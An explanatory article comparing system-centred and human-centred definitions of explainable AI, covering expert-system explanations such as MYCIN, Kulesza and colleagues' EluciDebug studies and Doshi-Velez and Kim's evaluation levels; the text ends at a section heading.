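# What makes an AI system explainable or interpretable: system-centred and human-centred definitions

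## The problem the definitions address

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers want systems to be "explainable" or "interpretable", but they have never settled what either word means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that machine learning conferences kept publishing papers that used "interpretability" as if it were a mathematical term, though it had no agreed meaning. Some researchers apply these words to the system and want its account of its own outputs to be true. Others apply them to the person receiving the account and want that person to understand the outputs. An account that meets one aim may not meet the other, because readers can be baffled by a true account or satisfied by a false one.

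### Models, predictions and black boxes

Most of these systems are built with machine learning, in which an algorithm works out from examples how to reach an output, instead of a person writing out the steps. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) breaks these examples down into records, features and targets. A record is one item of data, such as a person. Features are the fields in the record, such as an age of 35, a height of 160 cm and a weight of 70 kg. The target is what the system should learn to supply, such as whether that person has a certain disease. The algorithm adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs fit the targets in the examples reasonably well. The finished function is called the trained model, and its output for a new record is called a prediction, even when it doesn't concern the future. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to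 Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a program that computes a 70% probability that a message is junk mail and labels it as junk. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) uses "decision" for all such outputs, including ones that people wouldn't ordinarily call decisions.

A model is a black box to someone who can see its inputs and outputs but not why the inputs lead to the outputs. Deep neural networks are the standard example. They compute predictions through long chains of arithmetic on numbers set during training, and those numbers have no labels that a doctor or a loan applicant could read as reasons. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman et al., 2019), drawing on the computer scientist Ed Felten, lists confidentiality as a cause alongside complexity. A company may keep a fairly simple model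 secret, which makes it a black box to outsiders but not to the company's own staff.

A model can make accurate predictions and still be unsafe to act on. Lipton recounts how researchers trained a model to predict the probability of death from pneumonia, and it assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the data had in fact died less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had kept their risk low. An accuracy score on past patients does not reveal this problem, because the model was right about those patients, so someone has to find out what its predictions are based on.

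### Simple models and added explanations

One remedy is to use only a model that is interpretable by design, meaning one simple enough for a person to understand directly. Lipton mentions FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which trains its credit models by logistic regression and cites interpretability as one reason. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. FICO's features include the debt ratio, the average age of a person's accounts and the number of late payments, so anyone with the list of weights can see how much late payments count against an applicant.

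But a model's type does not guarantee that it is interpretable. Lipton's strictest test is whether a person could take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Whether a model is simple enough therefore depends on what a person can do. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions about the features, passes with five questions but fails with five thousand. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

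The alternative is to leave the complex model in place and add an explanation after training. In this literature, an explanation is information that someone receives in answer to a question about why or how a system produced an output. An explanation added after training, for a model nobody can read directly, is called a post hoc explanation. For example, a program that classifies a tumour as malignant might display the known tumours that its model treats as most similar. The doctor learns something useful from these examples but almost nothing about how the model calculated its answer. Lipton considers it an advantage that such methods do not reduce the model's predictive performance.

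A surrogate is a post hoc explanation in which a simpler model imitates a complex one and is used to explain its outputs. Kulesza and colleagues mention a neural network presented as if it were a decision tree. A surrogate can also be local. Lipton describes a method that fits a small linear model to a complex model's behaviour around a single case, such as one rejected loan application. A tree can match a network's outputs on nearly every case while computing them differently, so the reasons it provides may not be the network's. Explanations in words carry the same risk. Lipton discusses work in which researchers trained one model to choose actions in a game and another to describe the first model's strategy in sentences. They trained the second model on explanations from human players, and it learned to sound like them. Lipton warns that its sentences may be plausible without faithfully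 describing the first model's decisions.

People form a mental model of a system, an internal representation they use to predict what it will do, whether or not anyone explains the system to them. Kulesza and colleagues cite evidence that flawed mental models lead to misinformed behaviour. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants her email program to sort messages into folders. Suppose she moves a message about hockey from her colleague Bob into the "sports" folder. She believes the program has learned something about hockey, but it may instead have learned something about Bob, in which case it will put his next message about their joint project in the sports folder too. If the program showed Alice the words it uses to choose each folder, she could see the mistake and correct it.

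An explanation can therefore fail by misdescribing the system, or by describing it correctly but leaving the reader with a poor mental model of it. Researchers encountered the second problem decades before neural networks made accurate description the harder problem.

### What the expert systems explained

Expert systems were programs, mostly of the 1970s and 1980s, that gave advice using rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, one of the best known, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. One of its rules, translated into English, was roughly that if the organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that it is *Neisseria*.

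*Methods for Generating Explanations*, first published by Scott, Clancey and colleagues in 1977, describes how MYCIN generated explanations. Every rule was built from a library of 60 elements, each with an English template, so the program could turn any rule into a readable sentence. It also recorded which rules it had tried and whether each had succeeded. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program then displayed its current goal, the rule it was trying to apply, the conditions of that rule it had already established and the one still open. If the doctor typed HOW after an established condition, the program displayed the rules it had used to establish it or, if the doctor had supplied the fact, the words "You said so". Scott and colleagues held that if a rule adequately shows why the program took an action, the program can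 explain the action simply by printing the rule or its translation.

Explanations of this kind were almost automatically accurate, because they displayed the rule the program had used. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), Swartout acknowledged this advantage but argued that it was not enough. His example was a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis and explained its advice by translating its code into English step by step. For a patient with too much calcium in the blood, the printout stated that the program set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added the condition to a list of reasons. Some of these steps were only record-keeping and were more likely to confuse a doctor than to help. The explanation also left out the medical reason for lowering the dose, which is that high calcium makes the heart more prone to the dangerous rhythms that digitalis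 can also cause. The programmer had known this reason, but the code worked without it.

Swartout had some idea of what users wanted to know from informal trials in the spring of 1979, when medical students and fellows ran the digitalis program and asked questions aloud. One of them asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to explain in person that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. Nobody analysed the transcripts systematically, so the trials show that such questions came up but not how often. Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a new system in which an automatic programmer wrote the advisory program from a store of medical facts and principles. The automatic programmer kept a trace of its work, so the reasons behind each step remained available for explanation.

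MYCIN had the same gap. Mueller and colleagues cite its rule that an infection in a patient who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may be fungal. The program could display the rule, but it had no representation of how the valley is connected to fungi. In 1982 Shortliffe, who had helped to build MYCIN, and his co-author Wallis wrote in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* that its responses accurately described part of its reasoning. But they criticised the rules for omitting causes that experts know and novices need, and the explanations for taking no account of who was asking. In their prototype, users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10 and the program adjusted the causal chain to match. A user at level 3 who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones received an answer in two steps, or four after asking for more detail.

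By 1988 Swartout and Moore were using the term "recap as explanation" myth for the belief that a program explains itself by restating its steps. Poor explanations may have contributed to the commercial and clinical disappointments of expert systems, but it is hard to judge how much. Mueller and colleagues report a ranking of 15 desirable abilities for a medical program in which explaining its decisions to physicians came first and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth. They also list practical obstacles to MYCIN's use: there were no patient databases to draw on, the wards had no terminals, and a consultation took 20 minutes.

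Research on explanation declined along with expert systems, and Mueller and colleagues call the roughly two decades from the early 1990s an "Explainability Winter". Interest returned in the mid-2010s as machine learning spread. Users and outside parties could not tell how the new systems reached their classifications, so they could not justify relying on them. Developers often did not understand their own systems either. The problem had also become harder, because a neural network contains no rules in an expert's words that a program could translate into English. Even a plain, accurate account of what a system did, which critics in the 1980s had dismissed as inadequate, was now difficult to produce.

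### Three definitions and two labels

Three influential definitions date from this revival. In 2015 Kulesza and colleagues set out explainability as a principle for designers, who should "accurately explain the learning system's reasons for each prediction to the end user". Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, treat interpretability as an ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Miller (2019), in a survey of the social sciences that first circulated in 2017, borrows a definition of interpretability from Biran and Cotton: "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Miller treats interpretability and explainability as synonyms, which many authors dispute.

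Grammatically, the three phrases are about different things. Kulesza and colleagues wrote a command about something the system does, which is to explain accurately. Doshi-Velez and Kim define an ability, which can exist without anyone exercising it. Their wording does not quite settle whose ability it is, though they introduce it with the phrase "in the context of ML systems". Miller's "degree" measures understanding in an observer, whom other authors call the user and Miller elsewhere calls the explainee. It can vary between observers while the system stays the same.

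Readers of these texts often sort such definitions into system-centred and human-centred ones. A definition is system-centred if its test is whether an account of the system is accurate, and human-centred if its test is whether a person understands. Under this scheme, Kulesza and colleagues' definition counts as system-centred because it includes the word "accurately", so an explanation that misreported the system's reasons would fail even if it pleased every user. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition counts as human-centred because it includes the word "understandable", and Miller's does because it refers to an observer.

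The labels "system-centred" and "human-centred" come from readers of the definitions, and they need some care because similar terms have other uses. Rosenfeld and Richardson, for example, classify whole systems, calling a tutoring program "human-centric" and a self-driving car "agent-centric". Paraphrasing can also change a definition. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Miller for the view that interpretability is the degree to which humans can comprehend a black-box model or decision. This paraphrase omits Miller's word "cause" and adds models to a definition that covered only decisions.

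The labels misrepresent Kulesza and colleagues most, because "system-centred" suggests engineers with little interest in users, while Kulesza and colleagues work in human-computer interaction. In *Why-oriented end-user debugging of naive Bayes text classification* (2011), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues had already studied the barriers users meet when they try to correct a text classifier. The 2015 paper comes from a conference on intelligent user interfaces, and its definition ends with "to the end user". Kulesza and colleagues want accuracy because they expect people who understand a system better to control it better. When they tested their approach on people, it raised participants' understanding of the learning system by 52%.

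## Kulesza and colleagues: explainability as an accurate account of the system's reasons

Kulesza and colleagues define explainability as one of the two main principles of Explanatory Debugging, their method for correcting software. Explainability requires the program to "accurately explain" the reasons for each prediction to its user, and Correctability requires designers to let a user who finds a mistake explain a correction back to the program. The explanation has to be accurate, even though a vague or flattering one can satisfy someone who only wants reassurance, because a user who relies on a false explanation to correct the program will change the wrong thing.

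### Why the user does the correcting

The method goes back to *Explanatory Debugging* (2010), in which Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues argued that when a program learns from one person's data, only that person can repair it. The specialist who wrote the learning algorithm cannot fix a separate version for every user, and only the user can judge whether the program has learned the right thing. The junk-mail filters of the time, however, let users mark a prediction as wrong but not explain why.

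The group first studied what ordinary people think such programs do. They gave nine students of psychology and human-computer interaction printed transcripts in which every passage had a label, such as "Seeking Information", and told them that a computer had assigned the labels. In fact a researcher had labelled the passages by hand, and the group had then changed 30% of the labels at random so there would be mistakes to correct. At first almost all the students thought the computer looked for single keywords. For the last 20 minutes they worked with transcripts that included explanations, each with two reasons for the label and two against each alternative. Afterwards seven of the nine thought the computer considered relationships between passages, and five thought it used combinations of words.

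The result encouraged Kulesza and colleagues, because a method that teaches through explanations works only if people's mental models can change. But no program had produced the labels, so the explanations did not describe any real program, and the students absorbed them anyway. People's readiness to believe an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is accurate.

### Sound, complete, "but don't overwhelm"

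The 2015 paper divides Explainability into three smaller principles: be sound, be complete, but don't overwhelm. The first two terms come from formal logic, where a system of deduction is sound if everything it can prove is true and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues had adapted them to explanations in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013). An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is truthful about the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it describes all of the system ("the whole truth").

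An explanation loses soundness when it presents the model as less complex than it is, for example by using a decision tree as a surrogate for a neural network. It loses completeness when it leaves out information that the model uses. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of a model with 10,000 features, explained as if it used only the ten that best discriminate in each prediction. The explanation may be accurate about those ten features, but it omits the other 9,990.

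The principle "Don't overwhelm" works in the opposite direction. An explanation has to stay understandable and hold the user's attention, and Kulesza and colleagues recommend making it concrete, for example by referring to the particular message and the evidence in it.

The paper also suggests ways to check an explanation's soundness and completeness. To check soundness, a designer compares the explanation with the model's mathematics, asking how accurately it accounts for each term and whether the user can "drill down" into terms that depend on other terms. To check completeness, the designer uses a list of information types from Lim and Dey's study of what people want to know about such systems. The list includes the inputs available to the program, an overview of how it works, why it made a particular prediction, how certain it is, and what would happen if something changed. The paper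 offers no comparable check for whether an explanation overwhelms people, so a designer can only find that out by testing it on them.

### The email sorter and its equations

Kulesza and colleagues built a prototype called EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into folders by topic. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, a model that estimates how probable each folder is from the words in a message. If *c* is a folder and *d* is a message, the main equation is:

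Pr(*c* | *d*) = Pr(*c*) × Pr(*d* | *c*) / Pr(*d*)

The left-hand side is the probability that the message belongs in the folder. Pr(*c*) is the folder's share of all the messages the program has learned from, so a folder with more messages starts with a higher probability. Pr(*d* | *c*) measures how well the message's words fit the folder. Pr(*d*) is the same for every folder, so it scales the results to between 0 and 1 without changing which folder is most probable.

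To calculate how well the words fit, the program multiplies the probabilities of the individual words, where *f* is the number of times a word occurs in the message:

Pr(*d* | *c*) = Pr(*w*₁ | *c*)^*f*₁ × Pr(*w*₂ | *c*)^*f*₂ × …

It estimates each word's probability by counting:

Pr(*w* | *c*) = (*F* + *p*) / (Σ*F* + Σ*p*)

Here *F* is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and the sums run over all the words the program uses. The smoothing term *p*, usually 1, adds an imaginary occurrence of each word. Without it, one word that never appeared in a folder would make the whole product zero.

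The screen has a part for each term that affects the result:

| Term | Meaning | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(*d* \| *c*) | How well the message's words fit a folder | A cloud of the words. A word's size depends on how much more probable it is in one folder than in the other, and its colour shows which folder it favours |
| Pr(*w* \| *c*) | One word's probability in a folder | A note that appears when the user points at a word in the cloud, and a pair of bars for each word in a separate "Important words" panel |
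| Pr(*c*) | The folder's share of the messages | A bar chart of the number of messages in each folder |
| Pr(*c* \| *d*) | The final probability | A statement below the cloud and the chart of how they combine, and a confidence column in the list of messages |

An invented example shows why the bar chart matters. Suppose a message contains two words that the program uses, "stanley" (as in ice hockey's Stanley Cup) and "player", once each. The smoothed probability of "stanley" is 0.5 in the hockey folder and 0.1 in the baseball folder, and the probability of "player" is 0.4 in both. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for hockey and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for baseball, so the odds are 5 to 1 for hockey, or a probability of 83%. In the cloud, "stanley" would be large and in hockey's colour, while "player" would favour neither folder.

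Suppose the hockey folder holds 20% of the messages and the baseball folder 80%. Hockey's figure becomes 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.040 and baseball's 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032. The odds fall to 5 to 4, which gives hockey a probability of only 56%. An explanation that showed the word cloud without the bar chart would be sound, since "stanley" favours hockey by 5 to 1, but incomplete. If the hockey folder's share fell to 10%, the program would choose baseball, and a user with only the cloud would see nothing in favour of that choice.

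The two faults are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. If the explanation without the bar chart added that the program was therefore 83% sure, the omission would become an error, because that figure would be false. Similarly, a list of ten features from the model with 10,000 is incomplete, but a statement that the model used only those ten is false. The 2015 paper discusses the bar chart under both soundness and completeness.

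Completeness also required showing what the program could use in other predictions, so the "Important words" panel lists every word the classifier uses, including words absent from the current message. To avoid overwhelming users while keeping the list complete, Kulesza and colleagues reduced the number of words in the model itself. EluciDebug starts with the ten words that best separate the two topics and ignores the rest. The group had tested sets of 10 to 50 words and found that the larger sets did not improve accuracy.

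Users make corrections in the same panel by adding or removing words, or by dragging a word's bar up or down to change its importance for a folder. Dragging a bar up increases *p*, as if the word had occurred more often in that folder. A fixed *p* would gradually lose its influence as new messages increased *F*, so the program recalculates *p* to keep the user's correction in proportion. An undo button reverses any number of changes. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) extends the same cycle of explanation and correction to users who are looking for unfair bias in a model.

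### What the 2015 experiment found

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people, none of whom had programming experience beyond an introductory course. Forty used the full program, and a control group of 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only move messages into the correct folder. Everyone started with five messages about hockey, five about baseball and 1,185 unsorted ones, and had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible.

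Afterwards the participants took a written test of their mental models. They read three short messages about swimming and tennis, supposedly the only ones a program had learned from, then said how it would classify 12 new messages and why. Each classification had a single cause: an obvious word, a word with no obvious link to the topic, or the relative size of the folders. A researcher who did not know which group each participant was in graded only the reasons, because participants could guess the folder. The treatment group averaged 15.8 points out of 24 and the control group 10.4, which the paper reports as a 52% improvement.

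| Cause of the classification | Maximum | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious words | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Words with no evident connection | 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Folder sizes | 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Most of the gain came from the words with no evident connection to their topic, where the test favoured the treatment group. Those participants received an "Important words" sheet for the swimming and tennis messages, like the panel they had used in the program, while the control group had only the messages. The scores therefore show that people could read and apply such an explanation when they had it in front of them, but are weaker evidence of what people had learned about the program and could remember.

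The results on folder size are more troubling for the method. EluciDebug accurately showed the folder sizes in a bar chart under every word cloud, but most people in both groups still got every question about them wrong. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (*p* = .099). Kulesza and colleagues concede that the chart either didn't convey the information or didn't attract attention. The task may have contributed, because the folders started out equal in size, and the folder term has no effect when they are equal.

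The treatment group also ended up with more accurate email sorters, at least as the participants had used them. Kulesza and colleagues measured accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program puts messages in the wrong folder or leaves them out of the right one. The treatment group averaged 0.85 and the control group 0.77. The treatment group also labelled fewer messages, an average of 47 against 182, because its members spent much of their effort on words. On average, they added 34.5 words and removed 7.4 of the program's original ten. Each of their actions improved the score by about twice as much as an action in the control group.

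But the result reversed when the researchers retrained the classifiers with every word in the labelled messages as a feature: the control group's classifiers averaged 0.94 and the treatment group's 0.87. Someone with time to label nearly 200 messages was better off doing that and letting the program use all the words, without any explanation. Kulesza and colleagues accept this and recommend their method mainly where examples are scarce or the user wants fine control, for example over a project folder that will be obsolete before it is full.

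Another limit, more important for the definition, is that the experiment did not test explanations separately from tools for editing words. The treatment group had both, and the control group had neither, so the results do not separate the benefit of understanding the program from the benefit of being able to adjust it. People with higher mental-model scores tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was modest (0.28). The experiment supports explaining a program to its users and letting them correct it, but because nobody received an inaccurate explanation, it provides no evidence for the definition's requirement that explanations be accurate.

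### Whether accuracy helps the user

For that, the 2015 paper relies on two earlier studies of music recommenders. In the 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately. Their program found the 15 people, among about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, whose listening best matched a participant's favourite artists, and took further artists from them. It then used 100 decision trees to predict which of those artists' songs the participant would like. Seventeen people, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight recommended songs each while consulting explanations on paper. After every song, a researcher asked why they thought the program had chosen it. There were four groups:

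| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of the song | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the actual trees | 15 similar listeners, the program's certainty, an overview of the process |
| Medium | Medium | One tree trained to imitate the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the program's certainty |
| High | Low | A sample of the actual trees | 5 similar listeners |
| Low | High | A single feature, such as loudness | 15 similar listeners, the program's certainty, an overview of the process |

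Participants whose explanations were high in both soundness and completeness achieved three of the four best mental-model scores, while most of those given medium explanations scored near the bottom. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium explanations to work best and the fullest ones to overload people. Completeness seemed to matter most. People who received more complete explanations named more of the features the program used and fewer that it did not use.

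Soundness alone helped little. Participants with sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst mental models, and the two groups who saw the actual trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others. Soundness did benefit trust, as the three lowest trust scores all came from people whose explanations were complete but unsound. One of them, whose sheet kept citing loudness, said, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that".

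Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness, and Miller repeats the conclusion in his survey. They advised designers to reduce soundness and preserve completeness if users find full explanations not worth the effort. This advice is hard to reconcile with their 2015 principle that explanations should be "as sound as practically possible", which they support with the finding about trust. The study had only four or five people in each group, too few to settle whether completeness matters more, and Kulesza and colleagues present it as qualitative.

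One of its minor findings better supports the 2015 wording. The researchers asked participants to rate separately whether their explanations were accurate (sound) and whether they included everything important (complete). The two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. People given complete but unsound explanations rated them as slightly more sound than complete, when the reverse was true. They sensed a problem but could not identify it. If this holds more generally, a designer cannot establish soundness by asking users and has to compare the explanation with the system.

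The other study, *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), examines whether understanding a system helps people control it. The researchers gave 62 people an internet radio program called AuPair, which they could steer by rating songs or adding guidelines such as a preference for garage rock. Everyone received a 15-minute tutorial on how to use it. About half received another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it measured the similarity of artists and where its descriptions of music came from. All participants then used it at home for several days. The researchers tested their understanding at the beginning and end with six multiple-choice questions, weighted by confidence, so scores could run from −24 to +24.

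The people who received the extra 15 minutes of explanation had higher mental model scores on both the first day and the fifth. The others' mental models did not improve significantly through use, although their confidence in their understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The evidence that understanding led to control is thinner. According to the 2015 paper, the 2012 study found a linear correlation between the quality of people's mental models and their ability to control the system as they wished. Kulesza and colleagues had reported a more limited result in 2012. The soundness of a person's mental model at the end of the study did not predict satisfaction with the playlists, and it had little bearing on whether the person thought adjusting the program had been worth the effort. Improvement in the mental model over the five days did predict whether the person thought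 the effort worthwhile, but it accounted for only about 7% of the variation. These outcomes were people's own opinions, since nobody else can judge whether a playlist suits them. The teaching also came from a human instructor, and everyone who was taught got an accurate version. The study therefore supports giving users accurate explanations, but it does not show that inaccurate ones would have served them worse.

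### Accuracy as the test, understanding as the purpose

The definition is system-centred only in its test, which is whether the explanation is accurate. A designer can apply this test without users, by checking each term of the explanation against the system's equations. The purpose is still to help users understand and control the system. The "Don't overwhelm" principle limits how much sound and complete material the designer may show them. It may be a reason to accept a simplified explanation, but it cannot make a false one acceptable.

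The bar chart of folder sizes was accurate, but most people did not understand it. Whether EluciDebug "explained" folder size to them depends on what the word means. It can mean giving a correct account, as when a teacher explains fractions to a class that doesn't follow, or it can mean getting someone to understand. If the principle uses the second sense, it contains a human-centred condition alongside accuracy, and EluciDebug failed to meet that condition for folder size. The paper's proposed checks for soundness and completeness fit the first sense better, since neither tests whether anyone has understood.

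Later writers have used the two measures separately from the method they came from. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a framework for assessing explanation methods, lists soundness and completeness as the two measures of an explanation's fidelity. It says soundness does not apply when the same algorithm produces both the explanation and the prediction, which would exempt EluciDebug. That seems too generous, because an explanation can take every number from the model itself and still mislead, as the figure of 83% does. The framework also judges completeness partly by how well an explanation generalises, because users will apply what they learn from one case to similar ones. Someone who learned from the email sorter only that "stanley" means hockey would wrongly apply that rule to later emails once the baseball folder grew large enough.

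The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that research has concentrated too much on soundness. It says that an explanation is only a step towards some further goal, such as repairing a model, understanding its quirks or persuading doctors to use it, so researchers should evaluate explanations by whether they achieve that goal. This is a fair criticism of studies that measure only soundness, but Kulesza and colleagues also measured whether their goal, a better email sorter, was achieved. The argument for still testing accuracy separately is that some goals don't require a true explanation. A false explanation could persuade doctors to use a model, whereas a user who relied on one to repair a model would probably discover that it was false.

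### Models too large to explain in full

The harder objection is that the three principles cannot all hold for a large neural network. A sound and complete account of one would have to cover every number that affects its output, and nobody could read it. Any account short enough to read must either leave out most of the network, which makes it incomplete, or replace the network with something simpler, which makes it less sound. Miller notes that soundness and completeness conflict with the principle of not overwhelming the user, and concludes that such systems need careful design. Careful design may be enough for a classifier with ten words, but the conflict is much more severe for a network with billions of parameters.

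Kulesza and colleagues reply that designers should choose a model they can explain. They recommend models that can be explained with little abstraction and, where there are too many features, selecting fewer before training. On this view, explainability constrains the choice of model from the beginning, so choosing an unreadable model is already a mistake. They used naive Bayes for this reason and left open whether other models would be suitable.

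Their results give an idea of how much a classifier's score drops when it can use only a few words. With the same labelled messages, the control group's classifiers scored 0.77 with only ten words and 0.94 with all of them. The treatment group's lost much less, 0.85 against 0.87, because people had replaced most of the program's words with better ones of their own. So a short list of features need not lower the score much if someone who knows the subject chooses it. That works for messages about hockey and baseball, where anyone can think of useful words, but it is much less promising for recognising faces, because people can't list the features they use themselves.

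Another possible reply is that an explanation's length matters less than how it is presented. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compares summaries with detailed explanations shown either all at once or in stages. People who could open the details in stages took in significantly more content than those with summaries and reported a similar mental load. Detailed explanations shown all at once did not consistently improve people's critiques. These results support the "drill down" that Kulesza and colleagues recommended, and suggest that complete explanations overwhelm people partly because they are shown all at once.

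But opening an explanation in stages only helps if the reader can understand each stage. A user of EluciDebug who goes from the prediction to the cloud, and then to a single word, finds a count of how often that word appeared in a folder. Someone who inspected a neural network in the same way would find unlabelled numbers. For a network already in use, a designer following the 2015 principle can therefore give an explanation that is sound and complete only to a degree, and the principle sets no threshold for either.

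## Doshi-Velez and Kim: interpretability as explaining in understandable terms

Kulesza and colleagues' principle is hard to satisfy for a large neural network because it compares the explanation with the whole system. Two years later, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a definition without this comparison. They defined the interpretability of a machine learning system as an ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". A short account of an enormous network can meet this definition if people understand it. Much of Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper is about how to test whether people understand an explanation.

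### A dictionary entry with a human added

Doshi-Velez and Kim adapt their definition from Merriam-Webster's entry for *interpret*, cited in a footnote, which reads "to explain or tell the meaning of : present in understandable terms". They drop "tell the meaning of", add "to a human" and replace the colon with "or". In the dictionary, the words after the colon restate the words before it, so explaining something and presenting it in understandable terms are the same act. The "or" makes them look like two acts, either of which is enough.

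The verbs "present" and "explain" fit the two kinds of remedy for black boxes. If a model is interpretable by design, a designer can simply present it, for example by printing a decision tree with five questions. If nobody can read the model, someone has to explain it by other means. Doshi-Velez and Kim don't spell out this division, but they want to judge explanations in the same way whether the explanation is the model itself or a post hoc account of a black box. Their wording is ambiguous, because "in understandable terms" could apply only to "present". An explanation that nobody understood would then count, but they cannot mean that, since they call human evaluation essential.

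It is less clear whose ability Doshi-Velez and Kim are defining. They define interpretability as an ability to explain, although the word "interpretable" suggests a model that people can interpret. Elsewhere they write of a system that "can explain its reasoning". But a decision tree doesn't explain anything. A designer prints it and a reader works through it. The most workable reading gives the ability to the system together with whatever method people use to explain it. A network can then become more interpretable when someone invents a better way to explain it, even though the network hasn't changed.

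The definition does not specify which human must understand the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat this as a question for research and list factors that may matter, including the user's expertise and the time available. They call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks". A clinician who thinks of autism and ADHD as developmental conditions may take in as one chunk what a layperson takes in as two. Experts may also prefer a larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one. A scientist may spend hours on an explanation, while a nurse at a bedside may have only a moment. The same model could therefore be interpretable to one person but not another, or to the same person when they have time but not in an emergency. Anyone who calls a model "interpretable" still has to say for whom and under what conditions.

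### When a system needs to be interpretable

Doshi-Velez and Kim do not think that every system needs to be interpretable, and they give ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as exceptions. They consider explanation unnecessary if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use enough to trust it despite its imperfections. Collision avoidance can qualify only under the second condition. Ad servers are a doubtful example, because one that showed well-paid jobs mainly to men would do harm, and its owner might never notice this from the number of clicks.

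For other systems, they argue that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness in how people have formulated the problem. Developers train and test a model against a stated objective. If that objective omits something the developers care about, a good test score won't reveal the omission, because the test leaves out the same thing.

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of uncertainty is an estimate of a missile's location that combines several measurements. The estimate may be wrong, but engineers can calculate the likely error and allow for it. Incompleteness produces an error that nobody has measured. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk shows the difference. Data on ten times as many patients would have made the model's estimates more precise but left the mistake in place, since hospitals would have treated the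 additional asthmatic patients aggressively too. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017), a conference tutorial based on their paper, used this model to show why interpretability matters.

Doshi-Velez and Kim give several cases of incompleteness:

- **Safety.** Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system, such as a semi-autonomous car, might fail, so nobody can test it completely.
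- **Ethics.** A lender may want a "fair" classifier, but its idea of fairness may be too abstract to write into the program. The data may also contain a bias that nobody thought to look for.
- **Mismatched objectives.** A clinical system may choose the treatment that best controls cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also include scientific understanding, where nobody can fully specify what would count as knowledge, and conflicts between goals such as privacy and accuracy. In all these cases, an explanation gives people a chance to notice what the objective left out, though some readers may miss it. A doctor who reads that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia will be suspicious, but a programmer might not be.

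### Three levels of evaluation

According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, researchers usually supported claims of interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few features, and then looked for the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that both approaches relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation instead:

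| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts in the field or the intended users | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help |
| Human-grounded | Often laypeople | A simplified task | People use an explanation under a tight time limit |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | None; researchers calculate a formal measure | Researchers count the features in a linear model |

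Application-grounded evaluation provides the strongest evidence because it tests whether the system achieves its purpose. For instance, a program that gives homework hints should raise students' scores in a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with those that human experts would give. Because such studies are slow and expensive, Doshi-Velez and Kim accept human-grounded ones when the intended users are hard to recruit or the claim is about explanations in general. Kulesza and colleagues' test of EluciDebug is closest to human-grounded evaluation, because participants sorted messages about hockey and baseball that the researchers supplied, not their own email.

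Functionally-grounded evaluation is the cheapest, but it depends on evidence from the other two levels. A researcher who achieves the same accuracy with a smaller decision tree has made progress on interpretability only if someone has shown that people understand smaller trees better. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept it for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Their rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. Researchers who claim to help doctors should test their system with doctors, or at least in an experiment with a closely related task.

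### Three tests with people

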